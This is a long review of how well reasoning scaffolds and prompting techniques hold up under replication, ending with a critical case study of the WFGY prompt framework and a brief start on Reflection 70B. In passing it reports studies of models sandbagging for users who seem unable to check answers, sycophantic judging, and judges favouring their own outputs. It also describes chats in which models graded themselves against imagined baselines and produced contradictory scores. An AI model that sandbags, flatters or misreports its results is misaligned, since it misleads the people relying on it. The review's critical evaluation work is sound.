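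The outside check has to be accurate. GPT-4 wrote the tests itself, and a bad test can pass a faulty program. On HumanEval, only 1.4% of the programs that passed their tests were wrong. On MBPP, another set of programming tasks, 16.3% were wrong. Reflexion scored 77.1% there, compared with 80.1% for GPT-4 alone.

Other outside information has helped in similar ways, such as web search in SERC and a logic solver in Semantic Self-Verification. In the household simulation, the environment signals whether a task is complete, and Reflexion solved 130 of 134 tasks within 12 attempts, 22 percentage points more than the same agent without notes.

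The model must also be able to use what it learns. Shinn and colleagues tried Reflexion on WebShop, a simulated online store where the model must find and buy a product that matches a customer's request. They stopped after four attempts because the scores weren't improving. The model had feedback that it had failed, but its notes contained no useful ideas for a different search.

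## Replications on newer models and other questions

A gain can fail to reappear in a second test because the first result was a mistake, or because it held only for the models and questions of its time. Re-running an experiment with the same model, prompts, questions and scoring can expose a mistake. Trying the technique on new models and questions tests whether it is useful elsewhere, but a failure there doesn't prove the original result wrong. Exact re-runs are hard with commercial models because companies update and withdraw them, often without publishing what changed.

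### A partial re-run

Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, came close to a re-run. An earlier team, Khojah and colleagues, had asked GPT-4o to write Python functions from real software projects under various prompts. Rudyk and colleagues gave GPT-4o 195 of the same tasks with the same prompts, temperature and automatic tests, and averaged three runs as the first team had:

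| Prompt | Original study | Re-run |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 47.7% | 42.3% |
| Task and two worked examples | 51.6% | 43.6% |
| Task and an instruction to think step by step | 47.2% | 41.0% |

GPT-4o solved 6.5 percentage points fewer tasks on average in the re-run, a larger difference than either prompt made in either study. Rudyk and colleagues suggest that the two studies' overall results differ because they used different Mistral models and techniques, but that can't explain GPT-4o's drop, since both studies tested it with the same prompts. OpenAI may have changed the model, or the re-run's limit of 1,024 tokens per answer may have lowered its score.

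Comparisons between prompts within one study are still fair, since the prompts share the same set-up. Comparing a new scaffold with a baseline score copied from an older paper is riskier, because scores can differ by six points without any scaffold. Raza and Milic-Frayling copied their baselines this way, though their largest gain was far bigger than six points.

The benefit of the worked examples also shrank, from 3.9 points to 1.3. Asking for step-by-step thinking lowered the score slightly both times.

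Rudyk and colleagues then compared older and newer models from three companies. The table gives the change from the plain task in percentage points, calculated from their counts of solved tasks. (For GPT-4o, these counts differ slightly from the averages above.) The last column is for a prompt that shows the model both right and wrong reasoning:

| Model | Worked examples | Step by step | Right and wrong reasoning |
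|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | −2.1 | −1.2 | −1.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.9 | −0.5 | +2.4 |
| Mistral 7B | +3.8 | +3.4 | +2.2 |
| Mistral Large | +4.8 | −1.5 | +5.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | +4.3 | −0.5 | +3.4 |
| GPT-4o | +1.2 | −0.9 | +3.9 |

They conclude that as models get newer, the usefulness of prompting techniques changes differently in each model family. The step-by-step instruction helped only Mistral 7B, which had the lowest score without it. Each task counts for half a point, so many of these differences amount to a handful of tasks. Mistral Large has 123 billion parameters, about 17 times as many as Mistral 7B, so comparing the two can't separate the effect of a model's age from that of its size.

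### Five prompting techniques on new questions

Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, retested the ideas behind five published findings. They chose 150 questions from each of five benchmarks: CommonsenseQA, StrategyQA, NumGLUE (arithmetic), ScienceQA (school science) and a set of cognitive reflection tests, which are puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. They checked each question by hand because they had found many benchmark questions to be wrong, ambiguous or badly written. In CommonsenseQA, 10.9% of questions had punctuation faults that a simple program could detect.

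In June 2024, they put all 750 questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3, at temperature zero. Four of the techniques are supposed to improve answers:

| Technique | Text added to the question | Original claim | Result in the 2024 preprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot chain of thought | "Let's think step by step" | 35.9% average gain in accuracy | 0% on average |
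| ExpertPrompting | A description of the model as an expert | Answers rated better in 48.5% of comparisons | +1% on average |
| EmotionPrompting | A remark such as "This is very important to my career" | 115% relative gain | +1% on average |
| Re-Reading | The question a second time | Average gains of 2.5% to 2.9% | Significant gains for the two Llama 3 models only |

The fifth finding, called sandbagging, was that models give worse answers to users who seem unable to check them. Vaugrante and colleagues put a short biography of a very educated or very uneducated user before each question. Accuracy fell by about 1% with both kinds of biography, with no significant difference between them.

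ExpertPrompting measured the overall quality of answers as judged by a language model, so a small change in accuracy doesn't contradict its findings. The step-by-step result conflicts more directly with the original claims. The largest gain over all models on any one benchmark was 2.78 points, on NumGLUE, and it was not significant.

With 150 questions, a difference for one model on one benchmark has to reach about 10 points to be significant. Under the step-by-step instruction, Llama 3 70B's gain of 8.67 points on CommonsenseQA was not significant, but its loss of 11.33 points on StrategyQA was. Each technique had 30 combinations of model and benchmark, so one or two significant results would be expected by chance. The averages over 4,500 answers have a margin of error of about 2 points, which rules out a gain anywhere near the original 36% for these models and questions, but not a gain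 of about a point.

The original claim for Re-Reading was modest. If repeating the question improved GPT-3.5's accuracy by 2.7 points, a test with 750 questions would miss the effect about four times in five. The researchers' statistics fit a test that treats the answers to the two prompts as separate samples. A paired test, which looks only at questions where the result changed, could have detected smaller effects. The lack of a significant gain in GPT-3.5 is therefore weak evidence against Re-Reading. For the two Llama models, the test statistics imply gains of roughly 7 to 11 points, well above the original average gain.

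The team published an extended version in 2025 as *Prompt Engineering Techniques for Language Model Reasoning Lack Replicability*. It adds two older open models, Vicuna and BLOOM, and a technique called Rephrase-and-Respond, in which the model restates the question before answering. The team again found no significant difference for nearly all the techniques.

### How a gain of 4% became 115%

Vaugrante and colleagues challenged the EmotionPrompting claim using only the published results. The original researchers had tried eleven emotional remarks and reported a 115% relative gain on a set of tasks from the BIG-Bench collection, based on the best remark. Vaugrante and colleagues averaged the results over all eleven and found a relative gain of 4.42% on the same tasks and 2.58% over all the benchmarks in the original paper.

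Both figures are relative, so an increase in accuracy from 50% to 52.2% would be a gain of about 4.4%. Relative gains look largest when the starting score is low. An increase from 4% to 8.6% is a gain of 115%, although the model still gets over 90% of the questions wrong.

Picking the best of many prompts produces an apparent gain even when none of them works. Suppose eleven prompts have no effect, but random variation typically shifts each score by 4 points. The best of the eleven will beat the true baseline by about 6.3 points on average. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and reporting its score on another.

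### When the baseline already contains the treatment

A defender of chain of thought could object that the baseline in Vaugrante and colleagues' replication also included reasoning. In 2022, a model such as GPT-3 usually answered at once unless the prompt asked for steps, but many later models write out steps unprompted. The replication's baseline prompt asked the model to solve the task and write its final answer after a marker, so the model could write any amount of working first. GPT-4o's baseline answers averaged 531 characters, far more than a bare answer needs. Adding the step-by-step instruction raised the average to 931 characters but left accuracy practically unchanged.

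The objection is valid within limits, because the experiment measured the effect of the added sentence rather than the effect of reasoning. Vaugrante and colleagues suspect that developers have trained newer models to reason by default. They point out that GPT-3.5 often answered without written reasoning and still showed no significant gain. But it benefited more than GPT-4o, as we would expect if the objection is right. The extended version includes Vicuna and BLOOM, which are less likely to reason unprompted, but a weak model may also fail to benefit because it can't carry out the steps correctly.

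One test question shows the difference between the instruction to reason and the reasoning itself. It asks for a state where many people play the fiddle and that comes first alphabetically, with Alabama, Alaska and Tennessee among the options. GPT-3.5 answered "Alaska" without writing out any steps. Claude 3 Opus, asked to think step by step, put the states in order and chose Alabama. Gemini 1.5 Pro had an expert description in its prompt but no instruction to reason. It also wrote out steps, but chose Alaska.

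The replication measures the right thing for someone deciding what to put in a prompt. If a model already reasons without the sentence, including it adds length and cost for little or no benefit. Rudyk and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini often did as well or better with a plain instruction than with an elaborate prompt, while GPT-4o still benefited from more structure. But testing whether reasoning itself helps requires a baseline in which the model is not allowed to reason.

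### Repeating the whole prompt

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) used such a baseline in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*. The three Google researchers sent each prompt twice in a row, an idea close to Re-Reading. This might work because most language models process text in one direction, so the internal values for each token depend only on what came before it. If a prompt lists four options and then asks the question, the values for the options can't reflect the question. In the second copy, every token comes after the full question.

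The study tested seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek in ten set-ups each, with the models told not to reason. Repetition was significantly better in 47 of the 70 tests and never significantly worse. The threshold was lenient (p < 0.1), but chance alone would produce only about three or four wins and as many losses, far from the observed result.

However, the choice of tests favoured the method. Fourteen of the 70 tests used two tasks that the researchers had designed to show its usefulness. One task was to find the 25th name in a list of 50, and repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy on it from 21.33% to 97.33%. Another 21 tests put the answer options before the question, where repetition should help most if the explanation is right. The gains were smaller when the question came first, as it does in most multiple-choice tests.

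The researchers tested whether a longer input alone would improve accuracy by adding full stops to the prompt until it was as long as the repeated version. It did not, so the benefit came from the repeated words rather than the extra computation. Few studies of prompt scaffolds include a control like this. For example, someone who adds three pages of reasoning rules to a prompt could compare them with three pages of irrelevant text.

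When the models could think step by step, repeating the prompt improved results in 5 of 28 tests, worsened them in 1 and made no significant difference in 22. Leviathan and colleagues expected this, because models often begin their reasoning by restating the question. This restating also helps to explain why Vaugrante and colleagues, whose models were free to reason, found no significant gain from Re-Reading in four of six models. The effect of repetition appears to be real, but it largely disappears once the model reasons. Repetition is still attractive where a fast answer matters, because it doesn't lengthen the output, although it doubles the input tokens.

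### Repetition and blank space in an independent test

Yu, Heyman and colleagues (2026), in *A Reality Check of Inference-Time Context Augmentation Methods*, tested a more limited form of repetition on seven open models. They took questions with several sentences of background and inserted text after one sentence at a time. The inserted text was blank space, a copy of the sentence, a paraphrase, or an explanation by either the same model or the stronger GPT-5.4-Mini. The models did not write any reasoning. The software simply took the option with the highest probability. These are the accuracies on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, averaged over all positions:

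| Model | Nothing added | Blank space | Sentence repeated | Explanation by GPT-5.4-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 21.2% | 24.7% | 24.4% | 25.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52.9% | 47.6% | 47.6% | 54.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 45.7% | 46.6% | 46.8% | 55.0% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 40.6% | 40.8% | 40.8% | 47.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.6% | 46.3% | 43.2% | 52.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.0% | 67.7% | 67.7% | 73.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 73.4% | 73.4% | 72.7% | 76.8% |

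Repeating a sentence beat blank space for only one model, by 0.2 points. In Llama 3.1 8B it lowered accuracy by more than ten points, whereas Re-Reading had helped the closely related Llama 3 8B. These results show that small gains from repeated text need a comparison with blank space before anyone attributes them to the text. They don't refute prompt repetition, because a copy of a single background sentence still comes before the question, so it can't give the model the benefit Leviathan and colleagues describe.

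OLMo 2 1B shows how meaningless changes can raise a score. With nothing added, it answered nearly four in five questions wrong. Adding blank space corrected its answer at 18.8% of positions and spoiled it at 15.3%, a net gain of 3.5 points. When a model has many more wrong answers than right ones, random changes have more answers to correct than to spoil. The same blank space has the same effect each time, so the gain is repeatable and an ordinary significance test can't distinguish it from a real improvement.

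Yu and colleagues therefore built a test for direction. For each question they computed the margin

m = log p(correct option) − log p(best wrong option)

which is positive when the model is right. Suppose the margin is −0.2 and the inserted text moves it by +0.3, which corrects the answer. The test keeps the size of the change but picks its sign at random, so the margin becomes either +0.1 or −0.5. Doing this for every position, 1,000 times over, gives the number of corrections and spoiled answers that undirected changes of the same size would cause. A method passes if it corrects more answers than that without also spoiling more.

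Many gains failed the test, including the largest one in the table, the 9.3 points that Gemma 3 4B gained from GPT-5.4-Mini's explanations. The test may be too strict for practical purposes. The explanations corrected Gemma's answer at 14.1% of positions and made a correct answer wrong at 4.7%, and a user would welcome that net improvement. The test is more useful for identifying why accuracy rose than for deciding whether a method is worth using. The explanations also brought in knowledge from a stronger model, so their benefit isn't evidence that a scaffold can improve a model's own reasoning.

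### Voting with Gemini 2.5

In 2022, voting over 40 reasoning chains raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K by almost 18 points. Loo (2025) asks in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* whether voting is still worthwhile with much stronger models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained 0.4 points on HotpotQA from 20 samples. On MATH-500, its accuracy rose until about 10 samples and fell slightly beyond 15. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 98% with one sample to 99.2% with three and 99.6% with fifteen. Token use grew almost in proportion to the number of samples. Loo concludes that voting has become wasteful on problems like these and can add errors.

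The evidence that extra samples are wasteful is stronger than the evidence that they lower accuracy. Loo used 250 questions for Flash-Lite, so the 0.4-point gain on HotpotQA amounts to one question. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size, or hide a real gain of a few points. The slight fall between 15 and 20 samples is equally hard to interpret.

The procedure also differed from an ordinary vote, because a second model read all the solutions and picked the answer it found most consistent. Another model graded the result. Oh and Lee found that a language model in this role often misjudges which answer is most common, and the task may be harder with 20 long solutions to read. Loo attributes the decline to occasional wrong chains on problems that the model usually solves. But extra samples make a simple majority count more reliable on such problems, so the decline, if it is real,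 must come from the second model or from questions on which a wrong answer was the most common.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's error rate fell from 2% to 0.4%, so the procedure removed four fifths of its mistakes. The paper gives no question count for Pro, but the drop would be from ten errors to two on 500 problems, or from five to one on 250. These numbers are too small to support a general claim, but they are little evidence that sampling had stopped working. Loo acknowledges that both benchmarks may be too easy and recommends reserving voting for problems that a model can't reliably solve in one attempt.

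Voting still produces clear gains when a model has room to improve. In Ferreira and colleagues' tests of open models, it clearly beat a single answer on MMLU and CommonsenseQA. *Enhancing reasoning accuracy in large language models during inference time* (2026) reports that voting gained 9 to 15 points over a single greedy answer, while self-reflection only marginally improved smaller models not trained to reason. Like Althoubi's results, these findings suggest that voting adds less when a model already makes few errors.

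### Whether voting improves the reasoning or only the answer

A chain of thought is called faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Voting could favour faithful chains if models that pick an answer before reasoning, then justify it, tend to pick a different one each time. It could also favour unfaithful chains if a model leans strongly towards one answer before reasoning and gives it in every sample. Mehta (2026) investigated this in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, using four models and 100 GSM8K questions.

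Mehta asked each model for the final number alone, without any working, and compared it with the answer at the end of each chain. A chain scored 1 if the two answers differed, on the view that the reasoning must have mattered, and 0 if they were the same. These are the results with 1, 5 and 20 chains per question:

| Model | Accuracy | Average faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78% / 90% / 86% | 0.54 / 0.51 / 0.50 |
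| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% / 74.3% / 74.3% | 0.27 / 0.89 / 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98% / 99% / 98% | 0.44 / 0.48 / 0.54 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81% / 86% / 83% | 0.26 / 0.21 / 0.22 |

The most striking result is Claude's jump from 0.27 to 0.89, which Mehta interprets as overthinking. Voting can't have caused the jump, because the model generates each chain independently and each chain gets its own score. The average score should therefore be about the same for one chain as for twenty.

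The figures also contradict each other. The direct answers came from the same prompt throughout, which asked for the number alone. With one chain per question, Claude's chains were right 78% of the time and differed from the direct answer 27% of the time, so at least 51% of the direct answers must have been right. With five chains per question, only 11% of chains matched the direct answer. If 78% of those chains were right too, at most 33% of the direct answers can have been right. Something other than the number of chains must have changed between the runs. An accuracy of 74.3% is also impossible on 100 questions, which suggests that some of Claude's answers were missing.

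The baselines are also suspiciously low. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 each scored 78% on GSM8K, while GPT-4 scored 95.5% in 2023. Mehta's software cut responses off at 1,024 tokens and searched them for several patterns, taking the last number if nothing else matched. If it sometimes read the wrong number, voting would raise accuracy by correcting these errors, and GPT-5.2's 12-point gain would have little to do with reasoning. The gain could also be due to chance, since it was the only significant change in accuracy among eight comparisons (p = 0.031).

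Even with clean data, the score would be hard to interpret. A model gets 0 if it correctly writes out an easy sum it can do in its head, and 1 if its working introduces an error. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham et al., 2024) replicated part of the earlier research from which Mehta took the method, and reproduced its main trend under certain conditions. But after the paper corrected the measure for models' preference for particular answer options, the measure tracked accuracy closely (R² = 0.74), which casts doubt on whether it measures faithfulness.

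The question therefore remains open. Voting selects among the answers without changing the chains that produced them, so a better experiment would compare the chains that led to the winning answer with those that led to other answers.

### Random variation between runs

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, found that scores on mathematical reasoning benchmarks are highly sensitive to subtle details of how researchers run the test, including the random seed, the number that determines which samples the software draws. In Rudyk and colleagues' data, for example, Mistral 7B solved 3 fewer tasks with the prompt that shows right and wrong reasoning than with the plain task in the first run, 7 more in the second and 9 more in the third. The model, tasks and prompts were the same each time, and the temperature was only 0.2. A researcher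 who ran the test only once could have reported a relative loss of 4% or a relative gain of 13%.

Repeating each question many times reduces this problem but raises the question of what counts as a success. In *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, a Wharton School report, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked each question 100 times and scored the results against several thresholds. A model that is right on 60 of 100 attempts passes if the standard is a majority and fails if it is 90 correct answers. A prompt that raises the count from 45 to 55 moves the model from failing to passing under the first standard but makes no difference under the second. Meincke and colleagues found that the choice of standard greatly affected how capable a model appeared, and that changes to the prompt had inconsistent effects.

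### Errors in reading the answers

A test of chain of thought compares short outputs with long ones, so software that extracts answers less accurately from one kind can create or hide an effect. Suppose the software takes the first standalone capital letter from A to D as the answer to a multiple-choice question. It handles "Answer: C" correctly, but it records an A when a chain of thought discusses option A before choosing C. If every chain discusses option A first and the right answers are spread evenly over the four letters, a model that is right 85% of the time will score 25%, and reasoning will seem to have sharply lowered its accuracy.

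Vaugrante and colleagues tried many of the checking methods used in earlier papers and found a significant number unreliable. Pattern-matching rules were often too vague, and scores based on shared words rejected correct answers that were longer than the answer key. Model judges made mistakes unless the instructions were very precise, partly because the question itself interfered with their grading. The team eventually combined pattern-matching rules with GPT-4o and checked the results by hand, which few researchers do for thousands of answers.

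### Reviews of many methods

Surveys of prompting give some idea of how much remains untested. *The Prompt Report* (2024) covers more than 200 prompting techniques and states in its conclusion that it makes no claims about whether they are valid. Vaugrante and colleagues cite it as an example of the literature passing on techniques uncritically. It is fairer to treat it as a catalogue, but then a technique's inclusion is no evidence that it works.

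Jerge and Evans (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Inference-Time Methods for Improving LLM Reliability*, compared six methods: chain of thought, self-consistency voting, debate, Tree of Thoughts, ReAct, which alternates reasoning with actions such as searches, and Graph of Thoughts, which can merge partial solutions. Each lowered accuracy on at least one benchmark. Methods that helped weaker models a lot often did nothing for better ones, which matches Loo's results and the retests of step-by-step prompting.

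Jerge and Evans found that all six methods they tried helped on average on only two benchmarks, a document-merging task and GSM8K. On every other benchmark, at least one method made at least one model worse. The reported gains of many of the best-known scaffolds, including voting and debate, also come from GSM8K. Success on GSM8K is poor evidence that a scaffold will help elsewhere, because all six methods helped there on average.

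## Case reports of frameworks tested by their own authors

WFGY is a reasoning scaffold posted online as a file, with a list of claimed gains and an instruction to paste it into a chat. The letters stand for Wan Fa Gui Yi, which the project translates as "All Principles Return to One". Version 1.0 came out as a PDF in June 2025, and the project has since reached version 5.0. WFGY makes a good case study because its developer published the test prompt behind the gains claimed for version 2.0, and several chats that used this prompt are public.

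### What the file asks of a model

Version 2.0 is about a page of formulas and rules, which *WFGY Core 2.0 as a Text-Only Reasoning Layer* prints in plain text. Its central quantity is "semantic tension",

delta_s = 1 − cos(I, G)

where cos is the cosine similarity of two embeddings. The tension is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are unrelated. The formulas don't define I and G. In *WFGY 3.0 "Singularity Demo"*, a later post from the project, I is the intention and G is the behaviour that the model generated. The announcement *WFGY Core 2.0* instead calls them the inputs and the goal.

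A tension below 0.40 is in the "safe" zone, 0.40 to 0.60 is "transit", 0.60 to 0.85 is "risk", and anything higher is "danger". According to the announcement, the model should stop once the tension is below 0.35 or after seven steps, and should ask the user to clarify if it exceeds 0.85. If the reasoning "collapses", the model should go back and repair the smallest missing fact. Some rules set no tension threshold, such as the one that requires at least two distinct reasons.

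The file also has a version of the formula without embeddings, in which the model rates how well the entities, relations and constraints match, each from 0 to 1:

delta_s = 1 − (0.5 · entities + 0.3 · relations + 0.2 · constraints)

The wrong chain from the egg problem multiplies the price by the 7 eggs Janet used. It has the right people, eggs and prices, so entities and constraints could both get a 1. Even if the model detected the mistake and gave the relations a 0, the tension would be only 0.30, which is in the safe zone and low enough to stop with $14 as the answer.

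### A number without a measurement

To compute a cosine between two texts, software must turn each into an embedding, then multiply and add hundreds of numbers. The WFGY file is, by its own description, text-only and uses no tools, so this calculation doesn't happen. A chat model that writes "delta_s = 0.32" picks those tokens the same way it picks any others. The model does use vectors internally, but the file doesn't give it a way to read them out or compare them. Another of the project's posts, *I accidentally open-sourced a $1M reasoning engine that solves embedding-space convergence*, nevertheless calls WFGY an "embedding-space reasoning engine".

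The file also contains an instruction for the model to blend its attention with a uniform pattern, using a weight between 0.35 and 0.65. Attention is the computation that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. Any prompt affects attention indirectly, but a sentence in the prompt can't set the attention weights to chosen values.

Some of the formulas would do little even if software computed them. One is a gate that decides when the model may join two lines of reasoning. With the default settings, the model may do so only if the tension has fallen and

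delta_s · P ± 0.15 < 0.375

where P is the fall in tension since the last step, or 0.10 if that is larger. If the tension lies between 0 and 1, the product can't exceed 0.25. The gate can therefore block a step only when the sign is plus and the tension has dropped from about 0.95 or more to the middle of the scale. It almost never blocks anything, and when it does, it blocks a step that made a lot of progress.

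The file may still be useful. A model's earlier output becomes part of its input, so an invented number can influence what follows, and instructions to give two reasons or ask a clarifying question may help. In a February 2026 *Show HN* post, wfgy-github concedes that the text "looks like math" and describes it as a compact guardrail around the model's normal reasoning. By that description, WFGY is an ordinary prompt file, and only a test can show whether it improves answers.

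### The claimed gains

The launch post by PSBigBig, in *[Paper] WFGY 1.0*, reports a 22.4% rise in semantic accuracy, a 42.1% rise in reasoning success and 3.6 times the stability. It lists MMLU, GSM8K and two sets of questions about images among the benchmarks. The later recap in *WFGY 3.0 "Singularity Demo"* gives what it calls "very rough numbers" for two of them:

| Benchmark | Without WFGY | With WFGY 1.0 |
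|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.2% | 91.4% |
| GSM8K | 45.3% | 84.0% |

Neither post names the model that produced these scores or gives the number of questions. Both refer readers to the paper and its logs. They also don't explain how the 42.1% relates to the benchmarks. GSM8K accuracy rose by 38.7 points, or 85% in relative terms, and neither figure matches the 42.1%, so it may be an average over several tests.

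The GSM8K baseline of 45% is surprisingly low. PaLM did better with a single chain of thought in 2022, and GPT-4's first answers in Huang and colleagues' 2023 tests beat even the 84.0% claimed for WFGY. On the project's main page, *WFGY*, onestardao says the PDF was tested on "10 top AIs", but few leading models of 2025 would have scored so low under normal conditions. The baseline could have come from a small model or from a prompt that asked for the answer without any working. In the second case, WFGY would get the credit for gains from ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning.

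The project's descriptions of its method suggest that models did much of the scoring. PSBigBig's *A Public Semantic Kernel for LLM Reasoning* says that "prompt tests" measured the stability figure. WFGY writes in *Show HN*, a discussion of the launch, that each major reasoning step is "evaluated by the LLM itself". The launch post calls the work "independently evaluated" but names the developer as the evaluator.

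It is also unclear which version of WFGY is supposed to produce the gains. The launch post attributes all of them to prompting. But according to the main page, in a prompt the reset module only simulates its function, and users need the software kit to get the full 3.6-fold gain in stability. A note further down the page lists the reset module among four that the kit includes but does not yet connect to its core engine.

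The kit's sample program uses 32,000 random numbers instead of calling a language model for token scores, and compares the numbers before and after processing. It also generates G at random and creates I by adding a little noise to G, which fixes the tension at around 0.22 regardless of the question. The program can show that the code runs and changes a list of numbers, but not that it improves any answer.

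### A comparison inside one chat

Version 2.0 came with a test prompt that anyone can paste into a chat along with the file. It tells the model that it is evaluating the "causal impact" of WFGY in three modes. Mode A is the baseline without the file. In mode B the file works in the background, and in mode C the model follows the formulas explicitly. The model chooses its own short tasks in five areas, from word problems to planning, and fills in a table with five measures for each mode. It then gives an "uplift score" from 0 to 100 and a three-line rationale.

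The whole test happens in one reply, with the file already in the conversation, so the model can't produce a real baseline and can only write what one might look like. The model chooses the questions, answers them, and grades its own answers without an answer key, knowing which mode each answer is meant to represent. The scale has no negative values, so it can't show that the file made answers worse.

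Four public transcripts come from two chat services. These are averages over the five areas, calculated from the tables that the models wrote:

| Chat | Accuracy, mode A → C | Reasoning success, mode A → C | Uplift score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1, first chat | 0.55 → 0.85 | 0.00 → 1.00 | 87 |
| Service 1, second chat | 0.80 → 0.89 | 0.79 → 0.89 | 87 |
| Service 2, first chat | 0.93 → 0.99 | 0.88 → 0.97 | 92 |
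| Service 2, second chat | 0.70 → 0.95 | 0.60 → 0.90 | 92 |

The uplift score is the same within each service, even though the gains it is based on differ severalfold. On service 2, accuracy gains of 0.06 and 0.25 both received a score of 92.

According to the model's own output in the first chat, it failed all five tasks without the file and solved all five with it. One of the reported failures was on writing the sieve of Eratosthenes, a textbook method of listing prime numbers, in at most eight lines of Python. Any capable chat model of 2025 could write this program. The transcript doesn't include the program or any of the other answers the model supposedly compared.

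The table also contradicts the definitions of its own scores. Stability is 1/(1 + N), where N is the number of times the model had to go back. In mode C, stability is 1.00 on every task, so the model never went back. But every task in mode C also gets full marks for recovery, which requires the model to have found a contradiction and gone back to fix it. In mode B, some stability scores are 0.67, which would mean that N was 0.5, although N has to be a whole number.

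The other transcripts have similar faults. In the second chat on service 1, the average time to failure is infinite without the file, while most tasks needed one retry in mode C, yet the model lists this as an improvement of "+1 retry". It also reports an accuracy gain of 0.12, but its table shows 0.09. In the second chat on service 2, scores in all five areas, including coding, factual questions and planning, rise from 0.70 to 0.95. The model never describes the tasks.

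The headline claims of *WFGY Core 2.0* are 25–35% more semantic accuracy, 45–65% more reasoning success and three to five times the stability. The paper describes these figures as estimates aggregated from such runs on several models. Averaging over many runs would reduce random variation, but the baselines would still be imagined.

The developer has acknowledged the main problem in *WFGY Core 2.0 as a Text-Only Reasoning Layer*, which calls the comparison a simulation and warns readers not to treat the uplift score as scientific proof. It recommends running identical tasks in three separate sessions for a more meaningful comparison, and says the file does not replace proper benchmarks. This is good advice, but it undermines the headline figures the project had already published.

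### Scores given by models

The developer, onestardao, has also defended the use of scores from language models, arguing that a 100 from a model that normally gives 75 to 85 is a sign of rare coherence, especially if different models agree. onestardao also argues that dismissing such scores would mean dismissing good work. *Sharing an Experiment* promotes a related file with the line "100/100 from 6 Models".

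An unusual score may reflect something about the text, but that could be its length, confident wording or mathematical notation rather than its correctness. Agreement between six models would be strong evidence only if their biases were unrelated, and Kim and colleagues found that models often make the same mistakes.

Language models used as judges have shown several biases. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues added reworded copies of existing items to the lists in 23 answers. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model preferred the padded version about 91% of the time, compared with about 9% for GPT-4. Some models also seemed to favour their own answers, though the data were too limited to be sure. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng trained models to recognise their own summaries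 and found that the better a model became at this, the more it favoured them.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports that AI assistants' comments on an argument also depended on the user's attitude. The assistants were more positive about the same argument when the user claimed to like it and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it. All of these studies used older models, and newer ones may behave better, but a tester can't assume so.

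Scores can also change with the choice of judge. *brie llama 3b*, the page for a small language model, reports a comparison of the model with its baseline on 57 prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite preferred the new model's answers 84.2% of the time, while two Claude models, which split the prompts between them, preferred them 75.4% of the time. The new model beat the baseline with every judge, and the difference between the two rates amounts to only five prompts.

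WFGY's instructions push the AI that judges it towards approval. The main page tells users to ask the AI to keep "an open mind", and to ask it to "try" or "simulate" if it reacts defensively. For Claude, the page recommends asking it not to activate fact-checking. It then invites users to have the AI rate its own answers with and without WFGY. A high rating obtained this way is weak evidence, because the user has asked the AI to set aside the most important reason for a low one.

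### The later versions

Models often commit to a conclusion before they have enough evidence, and Version 4.0 addresses this problem. Its test, WFGY's *Governance Stress Suite*, pressures the model with demands such as "do not hedge" when the evidence is too weak for a firm answer. In one type of case, a screenshot suggests that someone has made a payment but doesn't prove it. Each case has a "before" and an "after" answer.

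The model gives the "before" answer under instructions to be decisive and comply with pressure, and the "after" answer under instructions to use the framework and stay within the evidence. The difference between the answers therefore reflects both the framework and the removal of the instruction to comply. A fairer test would compare the framework with a baseline that has neither set of instructions, and with a one-sentence instruction not to conclude more than the evidence supports. The suite also describes a second protocol that keeps the conditions more separate.

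Another weakness is that none of the cases seems to contain enough evidence for a firm conclusion, so a program that always printed "NOT AUTHORIZED TO CONCLUDE" would avoid every fault on the scoring list. The suite is not meant to reward blanket refusals, but to detect them it would need cases where a firm answer is correct.

According to WFGY's guide to repeating the test, a good rerun should show at least one of six improvements, such as fewer unsupported commitments or fewer ignored contradictions. A framework with no effect would meet this standard 98% of the time if each measure were equally likely to improve or worsen, independently of the others.

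As of July 2026, WFGY's evidence packages for version 5.0 contained raw outputs, verdicts and digital fingerprints of the files, and its reproduction materials were planned for later release. Including the raw outputs is a clear improvement because readers can check the grading. The fingerprints only show that nobody has changed the files since publication.

No independent evaluation of WFGY seems to exist. The Biggish's *Open-source WFGY framework claims 91% MMLU accuracy via prompt engineering, no fine-tuning*, an unsigned news article, says the same and adds that some of the project's comparisons used simulated GPT-5 behaviour instead of the real model. The project's main page lists a public exam on Terminal-Bench, an outside benchmark for AI agents, as "Coming Soon". Until someone runs such a test, the claimed gains remain unsupported, but not refuted.

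### What happened when others could check

The claims about Reflection 70B changed a lot after outside testing. Matt Shumer of the software company HyperWrite announced the model in September 2024, calling it the best open model in the world. It was a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, trained on data from the company Glaive AI to reflect on its reasoning and correct its own mistakes. Scaffolds are meant to produce the same self-correction, but Reflection 70B isn't one because its training changed the weights. The announced scores included 99.2% on GSM8K and 79.7% on MATH.

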